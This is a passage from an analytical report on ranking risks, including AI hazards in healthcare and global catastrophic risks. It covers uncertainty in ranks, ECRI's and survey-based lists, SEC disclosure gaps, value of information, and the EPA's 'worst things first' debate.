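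| Hazard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 54% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Wrong advice | 46% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Biased tool | 0% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Outage | 0% | 0% | 35% | 65% |

The attack is probably either the biggest problem on the list or the smallest, with only a 5% chance of being second. Its average rank of 2.2 doesn't show this, and a manager would want to know it before spending anything on the attack. A complete calculation would also vary the other three losses, particularly the disputed $20,000 for each victim of bias. A Monte Carlo simulation can do this by ranking the hazards again in each run.

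Another option is to report tiers and leave hazards unordered within each tier, though it is usually hard to decide where to draw the lines. Suppose the managers separate two hazards only if they are at least 90% sure which is larger. They can't separate the attack from any of the others, since the chance that it is larger than outages is only 65%. Only the attack's loss varies, though, so they are certain that advice is larger than outages. If every hazard that can't be separated from the attack goes into its tier, all four end up together and the managers learn nothing from the list. It would be more useful to put advice, bias and outages in order and list the attack beside them as "anywhere from first to fourth".

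Tiers would also suit the top five risks in the Delphi study, whose mean severities range only from 3.44 to 3.49. Their intervals for the chance of catastrophe all include the values from 16.9% to 18.1%. This overlap doesn't mean the five chances can't be told apart, because two intervals can overlap at their ends even when the difference between the averages is fairly clear.

A rough calculation shows this. It assumes that the averages reported by Saeri and colleagues are independent and have normally distributed errors, and it estimates the size of each error from the width of the interval.

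| Compared with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) | Chance of catastrophe | Probability that dangerous capabilities really has the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 55% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 81% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 92% |
| False information | 12.8% | Over 99% |

With a threshold of 95%, the first four risks share the top tier and false information falls into the second. The line is still a little arbitrary, because the same calculation gives only an 87% probability that competitive dynamics has a higher average than false information. Like the intervals, these probabilities don't account for mistakes that all the experts share.

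The averages aren't independent either, because the groups of raters overlap. An analyst could do better by bootstrapping the public data, ranking all 24 risks in each resample, and counting how often each risk ranks in the top five.

### Adding magnitudes to an order

Even when the order of hazards is certain, it doesn't show how much worse one is than the next, which a decision-maker may need to know. The health system's list runs attack, wrong advice, bias, outage whether attacks come once in a hundred years or once in ten. But the expected loss from an attack is 1.2 times that from wrong advice in the first case and 12 times in the second.

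DHS faced this problem when it ranked threats that physically cross the US border, including terrorism, smuggled drugs and weapons, illegal immigration, diseases and invasive species. Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016), in *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, explain that DHS had no time for a full analysis with weighted attributes. The deliberative method was quicker, but the resulting order couldn't show whether the top risk was materially worse than the bottom one, or which risks stood out from the rest. DHS therefore added a step that turned the order into a ratio scale, on which a risk scored 40 is twice as large as one scored 20. It used the scores to select stand-out risks for further analysis.

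One common way to get such scores is for a facilitator to give the lowest-ranked hazard 10 points, then ask how many times as bad the next one is, and so on up the list. If the managers say that bias is 1.3 times as bad as outages, advice 1.2 times as bad as bias, and the attack five times as bad as advice, the scores are 10, 13, about 16 and 78. Small errors multiply along the chain, so the facilitator should then ask directly whether the attack is about eight times as bad as the outages.

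Ratio scores are still judgments, and people find "five times as bad" harder to judge than "worse". DHS used these scores to choose what to study next, which is a sensible use for rough numbers. Dividing a budget in proportion to them would require them to be much more accurate.

### AI beside five other catastrophes

RAND, by contrast, chose not to base its comparison of risks on probabilities in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Congress required the study in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

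For each hazard, the assessment covers how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, whether the risk is changing, what could reduce it and how good the evidence is. It sorts consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes the loss of health or of control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people but brought down governments could therefore count as a catastrophe.

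The evidence for the six hazards is very uneven. Geological records suggest a supereruption about once every 15,000 years. Asteroids large enough to devastate the planet arrive about once every 10 million years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, RAND found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and called the likelihood of a catastrophe deeply uncertain. RAND argues that comparing the six mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal", and that even structured expert elicitation would probably fall short for such new or poorly understood risks.

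RAND placed the hazards on a chart rather than ranking them. The chart has two dimensions, the geographical extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence. AI appears on it twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a very capable system whose goals conflict with those of people. RAND judged that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes will stay constant or fall over the next decade, while the other four appear to be increasing. The uncertainty about AI is too large to say with any confidence how much its risk is increasing.

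RAND has good reason to distrust a single figure for AI. But Congress can't tell from RAND's chart whether the next $100 million should go to AI safety or pandemic preparedness, and any budget will imply an answer. A wide range with a stated source would be more useful to Congress than no figure, provided that the published ranking kept the range. RAND's criticism applies most strongly to a numbered list that omits the range and places AI, say, third, between two hazards with centuries of records.

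Overlap between hazards would complicate any such order. According to the assessment, one of AI's most significant consequences is amplifying nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If somebody used AI to design a virus, the deaths could count under pandemics, under AI or under both. Moving that scenario between rows might change which hazard came first, much as splitting the chatbot's harms changed the order of the health system's list.

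## Annual ranked lists and their known biases

Workshops and simulations take time, so the health system's managers may be tempted to copy a published ranking instead. ECRI has ranked health technology hazards every year since 2008. Its latest list, from January 2026, puts the misuse of AI chatbots first and hospitals' lack of preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second.

### How ECRI chooses its ten hazards

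ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) describes the process. ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts first nominate topics. They draw on incident investigations, tests in ECRI's own laboratory, hospital visits, published research, and conversations with staff and suppliers. They also have thousands of problem reports that hospitals and other users have sent in. ECRI's specialists and some outside advisers then review the nominations and choose ten. The final report weighs six factors:

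- severity, meaning how likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death
- frequency
- breadth, or how many facilities or people it could affect
- insidiousness, or how hard the problem is to notice before it leads to further errors
- public profile, which covers publicity and the interest of regulators
- preventability

Every hazard on ECRI's list must be at least partly preventable, but any one of the other five factors can be enough to include it. ECRI's description gives no weights or scores, so an outsider can't work out why one hazard ranks above another. ECRI says it picks the hazards it believes need attention now, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe.

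All four of the health system's hazards could qualify. The attack is severe, wrong advice is frequent, outages affect everyone in the building, and the biased screening tool is insidious. The six factors don't determine which should come first.

ECRI's actual list covers these hazards unevenly. Wrong advice matches the first entry. The second entry, a "digital darkness" event, can result from a cyberattack, a supplier's failure or a natural disaster, so it covers both the health system's attack and its outages. An attack that gets in through an old, poorly protected device also belongs under the eighth entry. Biased screening tools have no entry of their own. In the health system's figures, attacks and outages together cost $18 million a year and wrong advice costs $10 million, so managers who copied ECRI's order would put the smaller loss first and leave bias out. ECRI instead encourages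 readers to apply the same factors to their own facilities.

ECRI's published case for ranking chatbots first consists of examples and a usage figure. According to its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. When ECRI asked one whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, it wrongly said yes, advice that could leave a patient with burns. ECRI also cites an OpenAI analysis that found more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. This evidence shows that exposure is huge and that chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers, but not how often people are harmed.

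ECRI has since tried to fill that gap. In August 2026, seven months after the ranking, it expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care, and called for more data on them (ECRI, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices already in use. ECRI ranked chatbots first based on expert judgment, not a count of injuries, though it would have been unreasonable to wait for complete data before warning anyone.

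AI has been on the list for several years under different names. Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies came fifth in the 2024 edition, and risks from AI-enabled health technologies came first in the 2025 edition. An AI entry came first again in the 2026 edition, but it was much narrower. The health system's screening tool fits the 2025 entry but not the 2026 one, although such tools had not become any safer in between. As of early December 2026, ECRI does not appear to have released its 2027 list.

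### AI's place in five lists

Four other organisations published rankings in 2026 that cover AI along with wars, recessions and climate change. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) from the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, draws on a survey of the forum's contacts. The United Nations released its second Global Risk Report in September, two years after its first survey. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) summarises the company's annual poll with the French insurer AXA. The research and advisory company Gartner surveys executives every quarter, and Pogorelec (2026) reports the third-quarter results in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*.

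| List | Who answered | Number | What they judged | Horizon | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRI | Its own specialists and outside advisers | No survey | Which preventable hazards need attention now | 2026 | Chatbot misuse 1st of 10 |
| World Economic Forum, first question | Decision-makers and experts from business, government, universities and civil society | 1,302 | The one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026" | One year | 8th of 33 |
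| World Economic Forum, second question | The same group | 1,105 | Severity of each risk, from 1 to 7 | Two years and ten years | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| United Nations | People from government, business, civil society, universities and international bodies in 155 countries | 1,300 | Likelihood, severity, timing and the readiness of international institutions | Results include one year and seven years | 24th of 28 for readiness |
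| AXA | Experts and members of the public | Thousands | The most important emerging risks | Five to ten years in earlier editions | "AI and big data" 1st among experts, 2nd among the public |
| Gartner | Risk managers, auditors and senior executives | 308 | Several ratings combined into one score | None given in press reports | Four of the top five |

In a single World Economic Forum survey, AI ranked eighth, 30th and fifth, depending on the question. The questions covered different time horizons, and the forum also changed how it calculated the rankings. It based the one-year ranking on how many people chose each risk, and the other two on average severity scores.

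A count of first choices favours risks that a few people fear intensely. Suppose four people in a hundred choose AI as the most likely crisis and rate its severity at 7, while the other 96 rate it at 3. AI gets four votes and an average severity of 3.16. Another risk that everybody rates at 5 but nobody chooses gets no votes and an average of 5. The same answers therefore rank AI above the other risk by votes but below it by average severity.

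The forum suggests AI may have ranked 30th because respondents see the danger as fairly distant, or treat it as part of a more immediate risk such as armed conflict or disinformation. Disinformation ranked second over the same two years. Someone who worries about AI-generated propaganda could therefore have given "misinformation and disinformation" a 7 and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" a 2 without contradicting themselves.

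The five lists also concern different victims. ECRI considers risks to patients, the UN considers risks to the world's population, and Gartner's executives consider risks to their own companies. Gibson (2026), in *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks*, describes two categories new to Gartner's ranking that could harm a company without endangering hospital patients. "AI strategy miscalculation", in third place, means investing too much in AI, choosing unsuitable uses for it or starting before the company is ready. "AI-driven competitive displacement", in fourth, means losing ground to rivals that use AI better.

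Two lists contradict each other only if they answer the same question differently at the same time. The forum's ten-year ranking and AXA's expert ranking come closest to this, with AI fifth in the forum's 2026 edition and first in AXA's. But the forum's respondents answered in August and September 2025, and AXA's experts ranked AI fourth in their 2025 edition, so rankings from the same year differ by only one place. Most of the gap between the 2026 editions may reflect what people learned or came to fear over the following year.

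### Recent events and new topics

The clearest sign that people's priorities follow the news is in the UN survey. Six years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, biological risks and new pandemics lost more perceived importance than any other risk in the survey. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN news service article, they dropped out of the top ten in every region. Two years earlier, they had been among the most pressing risks in several regions.

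The fall in concern about pandemics more likely reflects fading memories of Covid-19 than a fall in the danger. In a 2024 assessment for the US Congress, RAND concluded that the risk from severe pandemics was increasing, though respondents might know of better vaccines or surveillance that RAND overlooked.

Attention moved to war over the same two years. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon each risk might materialise. This rise may be partly justified, because new conflicts are evidence about the chance of a larger one. It is much harder to justify the 17-place fall in imminence for biodiversity decline, since species did not recover in two years. The fall could simply mean that other threats now seem closer, because when one risk rises in a ranking, another must fall.

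The forum's one-year question is especially prone to this problem because each respondent can choose only one risk. The share who chose extreme weather fell six percentage points to 8%. A respondent who considers storms as dangerous as last year, but now worries more about trade wars, adds to that fall.

Topics can also rise in the rankings because they are new. Gartner's two new AI categories went straight to third and fourth place, and "AI and big data" climbed from fourth to first among AXA's experts in one year. Ipsos found that 54% of the experts who chose it as a top risk consider it a rapidly emerging risk. The higher rankings could be justified, because people are using AI far more. But none of these surveys collected data on harm, so they can't distinguish a growing danger from growing interest in it.

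Lists of "emerging" risks leave out, by design, many that are old and steady. A hospital that took its priorities only from such lists might neglect falls, infections and prescribing errors, which injure patients every year without ever being news. ECRI's list is better in this respect. Its fifth entry is misconnected tubing, for which manufacturers already sell safer connectors that many American hospitals have been slow to adopt. ECRI also warns that a hazard dropped from the list isn't necessarily solved, and that most earlier hazards persist.

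One of ECRI's six factors for choosing hazards is public profile. ECRI asks whether journalists have covered a hazard and whether a hospital affected by it would get negative attention. Bad publicity harms hospitals, so their managers have reason to care about this. But it also means that news coverage can help put a hazard on the list, which then produces more coverage. Press interest also affects which incidents reach the public databases, so a manager who finds chatbots near the top of both the list and the databases may be counting the same evidence twice.

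### Panels and category names

AXA's survey shows most directly how a ranking depends on who is asked, because it polls both experts and the public for the same report. Experts ranked AI first and climate change second, and the public reversed the two. The experts' ranking isn't necessarily better, because although they know more about many of the risks, they are also likely to work in fields where AI is changing their own jobs.

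Smaller differences appear within the other panels. For the next two years, the forum's respondents under 30 rank disinformation above economic conflict between countries, the reverse of the overall order. For the next ten years, they put biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in tenth place, while people in their sixties put armed conflict there. In the UN survey, AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and concern about AI's downsides and the power of technology companies grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. A global average hides such differences, and it can change between editions just because more people from one region or profession answered.

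Respondents may also have thought only briefly about each risk. The World Economic Forum received 1,564 responses, removed likely duplicates, and kept those that took at least two minutes and included at least one substantive answer. Rating all 33 risks over both periods takes 66 judgments, so anyone who did it in two minutes spent less than two seconds on each. Most people probably took longer, but the threshold wouldn't exclude someone who clicked through the form.

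Changing a category's name can change its rank. For the 2026 edition, the forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", and the risk then entered the one-year top ten in ninth place. The old name suggests spies and armies, while the new one also covers a criminal gang that locks a hospital's files, a much more familiar danger. The forum says that it wanted to make the risk clearer and that the underlying concept remained broadly the same. Attacks also became more frequent and sophisticated, which could also explain the rise. The forum could have measured the new name's effect by showing the old name to half the respondents and the new name to the rest.

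The lists also divide AI very differently. AXA combines it with big data. The UN's 2024 list grouped it with other "frontier technologies" but had separate entries for disinformation and for the concentration of power through technology. Gartner's top five contains four AI entries: attackers who use AI to discover software flaws, the two strategic risks, and employees who lack the skills to work with AI. That count depends partly on how Gartner divided AI, because a single "AI" entry could have filled only one place, and three other risks would have moved into the top five.

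Companies face the same choice in their risk registers, the internal lists of risks and who is responsible for each. Pogorelec reports that in a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, 54% said their organisations recorded AI both as a separate risk and within other entries. The share with only a separate entry fell from 36% to 23% in a year. Recording AI in both places helps companies find every problem, but anyone who then ranks the entries has to avoid counting the same loss twice.

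### Ranks without distances

AI's eighth place in the World Economic Forum's one-year ranking is based on about 4% of the votes, or roughly 52 people. The ninth and tenth risks each had about 3%, or roughly 39 people. If the respondents were a random sample of some larger group, AI's place in that group could easily be anywhere from sixth to tenth. The order is even less meaningful lower down, where the published shares round to 2% for every risk from 11th to 17th and to 1% for every risk from 18th to 29th. If a dozen people had made a different first choice, a risk could have moved by ten places.

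The scores in the UN's first survey were also close together. The *UN Global Risk Report* gives importance scores ranging from 37.2 for inaction on climate change, ranked first, to 31.1 for the risk ranked 16th, which therefore scored 84% as high. AI came 17th. A reader who saw only the ranks might conclude that respondents considered climate inaction vastly more important than AI, but they gave the two fairly similar scores.

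A ranking with several measures also lets a headline writer choose the most dramatic one. The UN news article opens with large-scale war now topping experts' list of fears, and only further down reports that inaction on climate change still ranks highest in overall importance. The article says war rose 16 places in "the rankings", but that rise was in imminence. It also reports that 36% of respondents think the effects of a large-scale war could reach a significant share of humanity within a year. Xinhua's version makes the much stronger claim that the same 36% expect such a war within a year.

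Publishing the scores beside the ranks would prevent most of these misunderstandings. The forum already prints percentages for one-choice questions, which readers can check. ECRI publishes no scores for its list, so outsiders can't tell whether chatbots ranked above system failures by a wide margin or a narrow one.

### The publishers' interests

Each publisher benefits in some way from the risks it describes. AXA sells insurance, and Ipsos' summary goes on from the ranking to discuss ageing populations and the need for an insurer to rethink "protection throughout people's lives". The World Economic Forum publishes articles linked to Zurich Insurance and Marsh, an insurance broker, alongside its report. Gartner, which sells advice on technology strategy, recommends that companies respond to the new risks it lists with a "strategic AI action plan". ECRI is a nonprofit with conflict-of-interest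 rules, but only members get the full report and its detailed recommendations.

The UN has a different interest, since it exists to arrange joint action between governments. In its survey, it asks how ready multilateral institutions are to handle each risk, and its report highlights the shortage of money for them. Respondents named joint action between governments as by far the most effective response. The UN would naturally ask about joint action and welcome that answer. An association of insurers might have asked how well private insurance covers each risk, and would then have found different shortages.

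These interests matter mostly before the ranking starts, when a publisher decides which risks to list and whom to survey. Respondents can't rank a hazard that isn't listed, although the forum lets them suggest missing ones, and executives won't often rank a harm first if it falls on somebody else. The interests don't make the rankings false, though. Failed AI investments, for example, are a real problem for Gartner's clients. In one of its 2026 surveys, only 17% of chief financial officers said that more than half of their AI projects had brought measurable revenue growth or savings.

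### What companies leave out of their filings

The best evidence that list-makers' interests affect what they list comes from companies' reports to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their "material" risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, compares these disclosures with the harm that AI systems later caused.

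Its researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The models' labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event by a company involved, and they checked whether that company had disclosed the relevant type of risk.

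For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include false answers, security flaws and unreliable systems, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings from before and after the incidents both covered the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident, but neither covered the type involved in the search changes.

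Disclosure improved greatly over time for some harms, but hardly at all for others:

| Kind of harm | Undisclosed, earlier incidents | Undisclosed, recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016 to 2019) | 19% (2024 to 2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

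The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose a harm in their filings once it can cost them money. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, but a country usually can't when its news becomes less reliable. Fraud fits this explanation well. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved criminals using a platform or an AI tool to cheat other people. The victims lost the money, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

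Companies disclosed the risk beforehand for far more system failures than social system harms. The gap is wider than it would be if companies just listed more types of risk every year and happened to include the common ones. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. If only the length of the lists mattered, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies, such as Alphabet, which had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

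The study recorded what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, which matters most for this explanation. Some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive, in which case the companies failed to report them. The 67% also overstates how specifically companies warned their investors, because the study matched by category and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

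SEC filings list risks without ranking them, so the study shows how interests affect which risks appear, but not how they affect rank. An omission is not necessarily dishonest or illegal. The rule requires companies to write for investors, and a harm that costs investors nothing does not belong in a filing. The health system's own risk register would have the same gap if it recorded only the losses that the hospitals themselves pay for.

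### Tests against later events

A publisher could answer many of these criticisms by showing that the hazards at the top of its old lists went on to do the most harm. No systematic test of this kind seems to be available for the five lists, and their questions would make one difficult. Neither "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" nor "a material crisis on a global scale" has a threshold that an observer could check. The respondents gave votes and severity scores instead of probabilities, so the scoring rules used for forecasters can't be applied directly.

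Individual cases are hard to interpret. The forum's January 2020 report ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and left them out of the ten most likely risks, although Covid-19 was already spreading when the report appeared. If a pandemic of that size has a 2–3% chance of occurring each year, a list that leaves it out of the ten most likely risks will usually be right. The tenth place for impact is harder to defend. In the 2026 edition, infectious diseases rank 27th of 33 for severity over two years.

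A fair test of an annual ranking would need many editions and events defined in advance. ECRI could, for instance, estimate how many injuries each hazard will cause among the hospitals in its reporting network, publish the estimates, and compare the resulting order with the following year's reports. Its new data on AI errors might eventually make this possible for chatbots, although a hazard that ECRI has just publicised will probably attract more reports.

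The publishers can fairly reply that most of them never promised forecasts. The UN presents its report as a snapshot of perceptions, not a prediction. The forum wants to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. ECRI says it aims to direct attention to dangers that people can do something about. A successful warning may even look like a mistake afterwards. If hospitals read about chatbots in January, train their staff and prevent most of the injuries, the top-ranked hazard will have done little harm.

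A list meant to direct attention should be judged by whether hospitals acted on it and whether fewer patients were hurt, both of which a publisher could measure. It should also favour hazards that people are neglecting. By that standard, first place for chatbots in 2026 is open to question. Almost every hospital manager had already heard that chatbots make mistakes, but far fewer would have thought about the quality of the water used to sterilise instruments, which came tenth.

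The UN report cautions that environmental risks lower on its list have become less visible but no less dangerous, and that issues with less attention often lose funding. A government that cut pandemic preparation because pandemics have dropped out of the top ten would be treating the attention they receive as a measure of their danger.

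## What makes a ranking useful for decisions

ECRI and the World Economic Forum publish their lists to direct attention, but the health system's managers have money to spend. Suppose they have $3 million a year to reduce harm from the four hazards, and each hazard has one proposed programme. Each programme has a fixed annual cost, and the managers have to fund all of it or none.

| Hazard | Expected loss per year | Cost of programme | Cut in losses | Loss averted per year | Averted per dollar |
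|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the network | $12 million | $3 million | 10% | $1.2 million | $0.40 |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | $10 million | $2 million | 20% | $2 million | $1.00 |
| Biased screening tool | $8 million | $1 million | 40% | $3.2 million | $3.20 |
| Outage of an AI service | $6 million | $1 million | 50% | $3 million | $3.00 |

### The largest risk and the best purchase

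If the managers treat the largest risk first, they spend the whole budget on the attack risk and avert $1.2 million a year. If they buy the bias and outage programmes instead, they avert $6.2 million a year and have $1 million left.

The size of a risk matters less here than its tractability, which is how much a given effort can reduce it. The largest expected loss is only twice the smallest, but spending $1 million removes half of the loss from outages and only about 3% of the loss from attacks, a factor of 15. Size would matter more on a list where the largest risk was thousands of times the smallest. Size also limits how much loss a programme can avert, so a hazard that costs $50,000 a year can't justify a $1 million programme, however well the programme works.

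Managers can usually find the best purchases by dividing the loss averted by the cost, but this can fail when each programme must be funded in full or not at all. Suppose the advice programme cut losses by half instead of a fifth. It would avert $2.50 per dollar, still less than the outage programme's $3. But the advice and bias programmes together would use the whole $3 million and avert $8.2 million, so the managers should fund those two and not the outage programme.

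The figures also apply only to the next $1 million. The outage programme would probably spend it on the easiest improvements, such as a second server, so another $1 million might achieve much less. If a hazard has been in the news for years, its cheap remedies may already have been used.

An attack could ruin the health system, so the managers have reason to pay more to prevent one than the average loss would justify. But the bias and outage programmes together yield $4.2 million a year after costs, and the attack programme would match that only if the managers counted each dollar lost in an attack as six dollars.

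### When to pay for better estimates

The attack's frequency could change the decision more easily. If attacks came 0.1 times a year instead of 0.01, the expected loss would be $120 million and the same programme would avert $12 million. It would then avert $4 of loss for each dollar spent, making it the best purchase of the four.

Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 0.1 and a 90% chance that it is 0.01. On average the attack programme would then avert about $2.3 million, so they would still choose bias and outages. A study that revealed the true rate would change their choice one time in ten. When it did, they would gain $9 million after costs instead of $4.2 million. In general:

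value of information = chance that the study changes the decision × average gain when it does

Here that is 10% of $4.8 million, or $480,000 for each year the answer stays valid. The managers could pay for the study with this year's unspent $1 million and use the answer in next year's budget.

Real studies make mistakes, which quickly reduce their value. If a consultant recognised a high rate four times out of five but also gave a false alarm in one of every ten cases where the rate was low, more than half of the alarms would be false, because low rates are much more likely. Even after an alarm, the attack programme would be expected to avert only $6.3 million in harm for its $3 million, and bias and outages would remain the better choice. The study could never change the decision, so it would be worth nothing for this purpose. If the consultant gave false alarms in only one of every 50 low-rate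 cases, the study would be worth about $280,000.

The same reasoning shows which disagreements the managers don't need to settle. Raising the loss for each victim of the biased tool from $20,000 to more than $30,000 moves bias to the top of the list of risks, but it doesn't change what to buy. The bias programme pays for itself at any figure above $6,250, so the managers can decide to fund it without agreeing on the exact cost of a late diagnosis.

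### The debate over "worst things first"

In November 1992, US Environmental Protection Agency staff and their critics met for three days in Annapolis, Maryland, to debate whether the agency should set priorities by the size of each risk. Resources for the Future's *Worst things first?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, contains the papers from the meeting.

Supporters of ranking wanted to end what they called "ready, fire, aim", the habit of responding to whichever crisis was in the news. They had a good case. *Science, Values, & Risk* contrasts the large sums Americans spent on protection from radiation and toxic chemicals with the small sums they spent on protection from everyday dangers such as car accidents.

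A problem has no cost-benefit ratio until someone proposes a remedy for it. Critics asked whether ranking problems was only an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. *From Comparative Risk to Decision Analysis* (Kadvany 1995) therefore urged more use of decision analysis, which includes swing weighting, to rank solutions. EPA Administrator William Reilly already accepted part of this argument. He had asked the EPA Science Advisory Board (1990) for better ways to compare both risks and options for reducing them. A fair reply is that nobody can design and cost remedies for every problem at once, so a rough ranking by size helps to decide where to look for remedies first.

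The biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution. Mary O'Brien, who had spent years on alternatives to pesticides and to chlorine in paper mills, proposed assessing alternatives instead of risks. In the health system, her approach would mean asking whether patients need the chatbot at all or would do as well with a nurse on the telephone. If a cheap and safe substitute exists, nobody has to know whether the chatbot harms 2,000 patients a year or 500. But substitutes have risks too. Nurses make mistakes, and patients who wait 40 minutes on the telephone may give up. Choosing between the chatbot and the nurses takes some estimate of both risks, which supports John Graham's position at the conference that the country needed both prevention and comparative risk assessment.

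Finkel and Golding's book also includes Nicholas Ashford's proposal for a strategy based on innovation in industrial technology. *Alternative paradigms* (Finkel and Golding, 1993) presents such proposals as alternatives to EPA's approach. A list with one row per hazard can hide measures that reduce several hazards at once. Suppose a $1 million team that checks samples of all AI output would prevent 15% of the loss from wrong advice and 10% of the bias that remains after the bias programme. The team would avert almost $2 million in losses a year and fit within the unspent budget, but no department would have proposed it because it isn't the best remedy for any single hazard.

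**Fairness.** The sociologist Robert Bullard's paper concerned unequal protection, which a ranking by total harm can't show. Vermont had already tried a remedy. Its committee judged each problem's effect on the quality of life by seven criteria, including fairness, according to *Comparative Risk and the States* (*Resources*, 1996) by Richard Minard, who directed the project. Participants found fairness remarkably easy to apply. Including a fairness criterion answers the complaint about what a ranking counts, but a community may also object to outsiders doing the ranking.

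**Democratic choice.** Some critics feared that experts would replace public debate and make Congress less central to it. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* describes budgeting by risk as an attempt to translate traditional arguments about spending into the language of science. A political choice, such as how much to value wildlife, could then look like a measurement. Minard replies that the states made the process more democratic. Vermont held 11 public forums and received more than 400 survey responses before its volunteers ranked anything. Vermont, Washington and Colorado also distrusted their economists' damage estimates. Washington and Colorado dropped or played down most of theirs, partly because they feared that a dollar figure would drive every later decision.

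The participants generally agreed that there were several legitimate ways to set priorities, but not on whether they were compatible. For a fixed budget, the objection about cost seems decisive against choosing risks by size alone. The objections about fairness and democracy are better arguments for changing who ranks the risks and what criteria they use than for having no ranking.

### Whether rankings have changed spending

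The best evidence comes from the American states and cities that copied EPA's exercise. Jones reviewed their projects in 1997 in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* and found that they generally did not move money from small risks to large ones. Money did not shift this way even in Washington State and Seattle, where agency leaders used their political influence to adjust priorities after a ranking.

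Jones gives two reasons. First, most projects planned a second phase to study the cost and feasibility of each remedy, but they did that work less rigorously than the ranking and usually gave up on setting priorities. They had a list of large risks but didn't know which remedies were worth funding. Second, legislatures still wrote the budgets, each agency programme had its own laws and history, and there was no mechanism for moving money between programmes.

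California's technical teams produced one of the most extensive studies by any state, but by 1997 the project had not ranked the risks or followed up on the work.

Smaller effects were more common. Ohio's governor directed $500,000 to environmental education to make use of the state's results. In Maine, people who had worked on the ranking helped draft an alternative to a referendum that would have banned clear-cutting. A project on the Elizabeth River in Virginia led to a study by the Army Corps of Engineers, a wetland restoration and a field test of ways to clean up sediment. Minard reports that when Washington's Department of Ecology had to reduce its budget, it used what it had learned to choose the cuts that would do the least damage, instead of cutting every programme equally. This is compatible with Jones's finding, because an agency can use a ranking to decide what to cut without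 spending the savings on a larger risk.

These examples have no comparison group, so Ohio might have paid for environmental education anyway. Jones and Minard both worked on comparative risk projects for a living, which makes their success stories a little less convincing. But Jones's finding that funding did not shift is more convincing, because his job gave him good reason to hope it would.

The projects that came closest to setting priorities had more freedom than a government agency. The Elizabeth River group had a single goal, and a project in north-east Ohio chose problems for which no agency was already responsible. Participation also mattered. In Vermont, the advisory committee's ranking differed noticeably from a public poll taken beforehand. Jones believes that taking part in a ranking changes people's minds, but that only seeing the result may not. If he is right, the health system's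 head of security will learn more from an afternoon of ranking hazards than from an email with the final list.

There is less evidence for annual lists. ECRI states that its report has informed policies, training and investment decisions for nearly two decades, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have tested whether a ranking of AI hazards has changed how money is spent. A simple test would be to ask hospitals for their safety budgets and compare how spending changed after a hazard entered ECRI's list with how it changed for similar hazards that narrowly missed it.

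### Ranking measures instead of risks

An organiser can ask experts about remedies directly. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025.

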